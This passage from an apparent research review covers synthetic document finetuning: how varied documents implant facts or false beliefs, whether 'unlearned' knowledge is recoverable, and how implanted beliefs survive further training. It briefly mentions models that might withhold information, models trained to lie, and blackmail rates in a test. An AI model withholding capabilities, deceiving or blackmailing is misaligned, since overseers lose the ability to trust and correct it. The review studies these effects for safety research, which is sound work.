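Research on teaching models new true facts had already shown why wording matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. One biography begins by saying that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, and spent her early years in Princeton. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half.

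| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording but the same order of facts | 41% |
| Five with the same wording but different orders of facts | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders of facts | 96.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about it. More training didn't help, and even a larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times failed on most questions.

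Allen-Zhu and Li found the cause by training simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when it almost always could. The model had linked the employer to the sentences that came before it, rather than to Anya. A question that gives only her name leaves out those sentences, so the model can't answer it. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography stated any of them.

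The cake claim could fail in the same way. If every document first described a Paris pastry school and then gave the oven temperature, the model might connect 450°F with the school rather than with cakes. Changing the order of the facts prevents this, and in the biographies it helped more than rewording them. This could be one advantage of varied documents over paraphrases. A syllabus and an oven review are unlikely to present the facts in the same order, while paraphrases of a universe context may keep the order much the same.

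SDF models probably need less variety than these small models did. When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote varied biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for people with just one biography. A model seems to learn from the varied examples how to store facts about everyone. Llama 3.3 had already trained on many accounts of many subjects before the cake documents. It had also learned to answer questions, whereas the small models trained on all their biographies before any questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, one biography per person was enough for 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half.

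A model can retrieve a fact without being able to use it. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, a later part of the same project, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that language models retrieve stored facts very well but struggle with even simple classification, such as deciding whether a stored number is odd or even. Similarly, in SDF, paraphrases are enough for direct questions but not for indirect ones.

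### Writing out the connections

Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, lists the people, things and ideas in each text, then has a language model describe how pairs or groups of three of them are related. This produced 455 million tokens of new text.

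They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it four-option questions about the books without showing it the books. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original books gave 38.2%, slightly worse than no training. Repeated paraphrasing helped, but each additional batch added less than EntiGraph did, so they stopped at 38 million tokens.

GPT-4, which wrote the EntiGraph text, might have added knowledge of its own. To check, Yang and colleagues replaced it with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Accuracy was lower, but as the amount of text grew, it rose at the same rate as with GPT-4. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the way EntiGraph rearranges the books.

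They also built a mathematical model of why this works, and it has an awkward implication for SDF. It assumes that a language model memorises only the connections it has read. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, the model doesn't connect A with C until some text does so explicitly. EntiGraph finds such chains and writes out the missing links. Accuracy should then follow a curve of the form

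accuracy ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here t is the amount of synthetic text, and p is the share of connections already in the books. C is the further share that EntiGraph can eventually add by following chains. Some connections take longer to write out than others, so μₖ is the share of connections of kind k, and aₖ is the rate at which that kind appears. As t grows, the bracket rises from 0 towards 1, so accuracy rises from p towards p + C.

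Suppose one cake document says that professional bakers use 450°F and another says that very hot ovens wear out their door seals. In this mathematical model, a language model trained on both could not answer questions about bakers' door seals unless a third document stated the connection. More varied documents would improve its answers to indirect questions only because they state more of the consequences.

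The curve closely fits the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, but this only modestly supports the assumption behind it, because a formula with so many adjustable quantities can fit many smooth curves. One of the researchers' examples also counts against the assumption. Their model drew on two separate articles when asked to compare a writer's commentary on American dentistry with the film *Fight Club*, although EntiGraph never generates text about two articles at once. Sutradhar and Roger's models likewise worked out simple consequences of claims they had never trained on, though with the claim in the prompt.

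### From paraphrases to study methods

More recent methods use a wider range of text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ways to study each source page and then carry them out. For a page about an engineering award, the model might make a timeline of the winners, write a rhyme containing their names, or connect each winner with something familiar.

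They tested this on obscure questions from the SimpleQA benchmark whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the relevant pages, or on about four billion words of text generated from them, then asked it the questions without showing it the pages.

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The Wikipedia pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
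| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The last result slightly exceeds the 65.9% that the original model scored with the relevant page in its prompt. Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a page. However, the method is very inefficient, using four billion words, or more than a million for each of the 3,449 questions.

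The best score came when the model was given the type of test before choosing its study methods. Without that information it reached 63.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on tailoring the text to the test. On questions about company accounts, the text written without it scored slightly higher than the tailored text. Apollo Research reported large gains from writing documents closer to the task, but its goal was for models to act on a claim unprompted, which is harder than answering a question about it.

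Results on the company accounts also show the limits of this approach. On questions that only ask for information from the accounts, Active Reading scored 66.2%, compared with 84.7% for the original model with the source in its prompt. Across the full set, which includes numerical and logical reasoning, the scores were 26.8% and 44.4%. Much of the work on new facts tests whether a model can recall information from its training documents, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that implanted beliefs will affect related ones.

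The results also support mixing in ordinary text. When Lin and colleagues added many other Wikipedia pages to the training set, the model answered fewer of the original questions. They then raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and included more ordinary pretraining text. Performance recovered, even though the pages needed for the test made up a smaller share of the data. Because they made both changes together, the ordinary text may explain only part of the recovery.

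A simple pipeline can produce useful variety. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used just seven fixed prompts, asking for things like key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers, or the consequences of what a text says. With the same number of training tokens, the method matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading. In one test, increasing the number of generated texts per passage from five to 27 raised accuracy from 58.2% to 70.7%. They also found that methods that train the writing model with reinforcement learning can do well with little text, but their output becomes less varied as the amount grows.

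Using different writing models can also add variety. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), training on official clinical guidelines rewritten by four language models worked substantially better than using rewrites from one. Some of the benefit may come from having more text, since each model rewrote the guidelines independently. SDF studies usually use a single writing model for each claim, which may be why one name can appear hundreds of thousands of times.

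### New wording or new content?

Generated text can help a model by repeating a fact in new words and a new order, which makes the fact easier to retrieve. It may also state consequences that the original text left out. One of the seven prompts in *SPA* is explicitly for generating such consequences.

*KItCAT* (2026) comes close to isolating the first effect. Its method corrupts parts of the text the model reads during training, for example by masking them, so the model can't rely on the exact words that came before. This adds no new statements, but it improved answers to questions about the training texts. The improvement was comparable to having five to nine times as much augmented text. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked best.

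So at least some of the benefit of variety comes from breaking the model's dependence on particular wording. This supports Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation for direct questions, but it doesn't show that corrupted text would help a model apply the cake claim to a bakery's repair budget. If it did, the benefit of variety couldn't come only from including the answers in the training documents. An SDF study could test this by training one model on ordinary paraphrases of a universe context and another on corrupted ones, then asking both only about consequences that the context omits.

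The comparison with true facts has another limit. The model had not been trained on earlier biographies of the invented people, and a Wikipedia page rarely contradicts what a model has already learned about an obscure award. The cake documents, however, contradict what the model has learned about baking at 350°F. Fresh wording may therefore also help egregious claims overcome earlier training, which would explain why repeating documents weakened the implanting of those claims more.

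## What happens to the belief under further training

Prompts, debates and search results don't change a model's weights. If the cake model still answers 450°F through all of them, its old knowledge of 350°F may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but not elicited by any of the prompts. Further training can help distinguish these cases because it can undo a general habit of giving new answers in place of old ones.

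The difference matters most when developers use SDF to replace hazardous knowledge. If a model gives false instructions for ricin but still has the true ones in its weights, someone who can finetune it might recover the true instructions without already knowing them.

### Correcting half the claims

Suppose researchers implant 100 false claims on unrelated subjects in one model. They pick 50 at random and train the model on the truth about those, such as that cakes bake at 350°F and that gravity follows an inverse square law. Then they ask about the other 50, including how Kansas voted on abortion in 2022. The model can't infer the Kansas result from facts about cakes or gravity, so if it now answers correctly, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

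Suppose the original model answers 45 of those 50 questions correctly and the SDF model only 5. If correcting the other half of the claims brings the score back to 40, SDF hid most of the old knowledge rather than removing it. If the score stays at 5, SDF may have overwritten that knowledge, or it may have hidden each fact separately, so that uncovering one doesn't uncover the others.

The test requires claims whose true versions the model could give before the false belief was implanted. Claims about events after the knowledge cutoff don't work, because there is no old answer to recover.

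### Recovering facts that models had "unlearned"

Six months before Wang and colleagues published their work on SDF, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this kind of test on methods for removing knowledge from a model. They mostly used Llama 3 8B. The facts to be removed came from the model's original training and covered the years of twentieth-century events, answers to exam questions in many subjects, and hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity.

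They tried three removal methods:

- Gradient difference trains the model to make the target facts less likely while preserving its other knowledge.
- RMU disrupts the model's activations when it reads about the target subject.
- Random incorrect answer (RIA) trains the model on false statements made from the wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

RIA is the closest to SDF. One example question is about the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. The correct answer is 1975, and the wrong options are 1971, 1973 and 1978.

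After applying a method, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They compared the result with that of the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining)

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, including RIA. Guessing among four options would give a score of 25%, which is too low to explain this. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%.

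The RIA result is still only a rough guide to SDF. RIA had lowered accuracy less than the other methods, so there was less to recover. It also trains the model on several contradictory wrong answers to each question, so the model has no single false year to believe. Training on 40,000 documents that agree on one false answer and give reasons for it might alter the old knowledge more.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned through finetuning. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people, then tried to remove this knowledge. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but under 35% for gradient difference and RIA. That is close to no recovery, since a model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining.

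The birthday result was sensitive to the data. In an earlier version, some names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. After a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find and remove the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered the information for those two methods.

They suspect that finetuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. That would put SDF at a disadvantage, because the model learns the implanted claim through finetuning but learned the reference claim in its original training. Training the model to drop the implanted 450°F might then work better than using SDF to remove the original 350°F. But the evidence for this is one dataset of bare birth years, which the model has no reason to connect with anything else it knows.

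Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining can recover facts that a model has been trained to suppress selectively. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep the rest. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%. They warn that the test might still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model.

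### The same standard for implanted beliefs

Roger, who also worked on Wang and colleagues' study, proposed a version of this test for SDF in April 2025. Researchers would teach a model 100 false facts, train it to tell true from false using 50 of them, and test whether it can also do so for the other 50. He thought the models in that study would fail, and so would the models he and Deeb had taught false facts.

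He wanted a stricter test because behavioural tests may not be trustworthy for powerful models that understand their situation. Such a model might have a reason to withhold information. Training it on examples of the task is an efficient way to get it to perform as well as it can.

Wang and colleagues listed a similar test as future work. A model would pass if it could not distinguish its true beliefs from the inserted ones "even after finetuning the model to do so".

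No SDF study appears to have run the test since, including those by Slocum and colleagues and Sutradhar and Roger.

The closest evidence to Roger's finetuning test comes from the adversarial probe, which detected most of the implanted falsehoods left out of its training. Finetuning can change far more of a model than a linear probe can read, so a model whose implanted falsehoods are detected by the probe would very probably fail Roger's test too. Finetuning might also expose the few falsehoods that the probe missed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

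But failing Roger's test would not prove that a model remembers the truth. After training on 50 examples, the model might reject the other false claims because they share the tone of surprise common in synthetic documents. Asking for the right oven temperature without offering any options avoids this problem, because the model can't produce 350°F just by noticing that something is odd about 450°F.

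### Training on something else

In an easier test, Wang and colleagues finetuned their SDF models on worked mathematical reasoning unrelated to the implanted claims, and belief did not fall. They argued that unrelated training should not weaken a belief the model really holds.

The result rules out an implant so fragile that almost any change to the weights would destroy it. But training on mathematics did not push the model back towards its old answers. A model that had only learned to talk as if cakes are baked at 450°F could also keep that habit through long training on equations.

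Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI that promotes animal welfare before the model had learned to hold conversations. They then gave it much broader training, on 200,000 examples of instruction following, science and software engineering. The model still put the probability that invented things from the documents were real at about 95%, compared with 53% for a control model that had not seen the documents.

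The behaviour was less durable. The model scored 46 and the control model 29 on a 100-point scale of how clearly their answers showed the described concern for animals. Nutter and colleagues also took the change that the documents had made to the weights before the conversational training and added it to the finished control model, which they call grafting. The grafted model scored 72, so the conversational training had probably weakened the effect of the documents.

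They found a larger loss in 120-billion-parameter models that Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about a constitution. The table shows how often the models used blackmail in a test. The figures from before conversational training come from Cho and colleagues.

| Stage of training | Control model | Constitution documents | Documents' effect grafted on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before conversational training | 19% | 0% | Not tested |
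| After conversational training | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

A false claim about baking cakes may last better than the values these documents were meant to instil, because ordinary conversational training doesn't cover ovens. It does teach models how to behave, which could compete directly with the constitution. The results still show that testing a model straight after synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can overstate how much the documents will affect its behaviour after further training.

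Further training can also strengthen a belief that the documents were supposed to discourage. In earlier work, Mayne and colleagues found that models come to believe claims even when each document begins and ends with a warning that it is fiction. One such claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Penman (2026) repeated this with Qwen3-8B in *Epistemic Goggles*, and the models identified such claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

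Penman then trained a separate module to adjust each update to the model's weights so that the model would learn the content as fiction. The resulting models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, and continued to do so when further training pushed them back towards believing the claims. Models treated with earlier methods reverted to believing them.

Mayne and colleagues explain that a model can learn a document's content and remember that it is false, but that this state is unstable and the model eventually leaves it under continued finetuning. If a model first treated the cake documents as a pretence, as the role-play explanation suggests, more training on them might turn the pretence into something closer to ordinary belief. Neither study tested this directly, because their documents carried explicit warnings and ordinary SDF documents do not.

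### Losing track of what is real

SDF is itself further training for a model that has already learned to be an assistant, and it can disturb beliefs that have nothing to do with the claim. Nutter and colleagues call one such change reality drift, which means that the model becomes worse at telling real things from invented ones. They measure it with the real-or-fictional question that Sutradhar and Roger later borrowed, and calculate a score:

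separation = (average probability of "real" for real things) − (average for invented things)

In Sutradhar and Roger's study, ordinary SDF on a single claim lowered the average score from 93.8 to 62.0 out of 100. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the damage.

After Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on documents about an AI's hidden habits, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Truth probes on the same models' activations showed a larger change for real things, whose average probability of being real fell from 76% to 60%, than for invented things, whose average rose from 45% to 50%. By both measures, the model distinguished less clearly between real and invented things.

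Nutter and colleagues also implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B, one per model. The comparison includes a grafted model and an SDF model from earlier in training, when it believed its claim about as strongly as the grafted model did.

| Model | Belief in the implanted claims | Separation of real and invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8% | 87.3 points |
| SDF, full training | 92.8% | 67.4 points |
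| SDF, earlier in training | 84.2% | 60.3 points |
| Grafted | 81.8% | 80.5 points |

At similar levels of belief, ordinary SDF reduced the model's separation by 27 points and grafting reduced it by about 7. So the model can believe the claim without most of the drift, which seems to come largely from training on documents after the model has learned to be an assistant.

A masked tag in front of each document also helps. In a control experiment on the models with hidden habits, it cut the average probability the models assigned to invented things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. It also reduced the trained behaviour by 12.8 points on average. Slocum and colleagues normally use such a tag, so reality drift may have affected their results less than those of studies without one.

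Drift in a model's general behaviour can look like generalisation of an implanted belief, and questions about unrelated inventions show how much of the apparent spread it could explain. Suppose researchers train a model to believe in a new dwarf planet, then ask about 100 invented consequences, such as a space mission to visit it. The original model accepts 20 and the trained model accepts 60. But if the trained model also accepts 40 of 100 invented statements about medieval trade, where the original accepted 10, a greater tendency to accept any invented statement could explain 30 of the 40 extra acceptances about the planet, leaving only 10 as evidence that the model had connected those consequences with its belief in the planet.

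Nutter and colleagues describe the same problem for model organisms. If researchers use SDF to make a model lie about one subject and it starts lying about others, they can't tell whether the lying has generalised or the training has damaged the model.

Drift could also distort the results of the relearning test. Training on the truth about 50 false claims might restore some of the model's general tendency to doubt claims, and it would then reject the other 50 without recovering the truth about them. This is another reason to ask the model for the true answer, and to check whether it also regains its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones.
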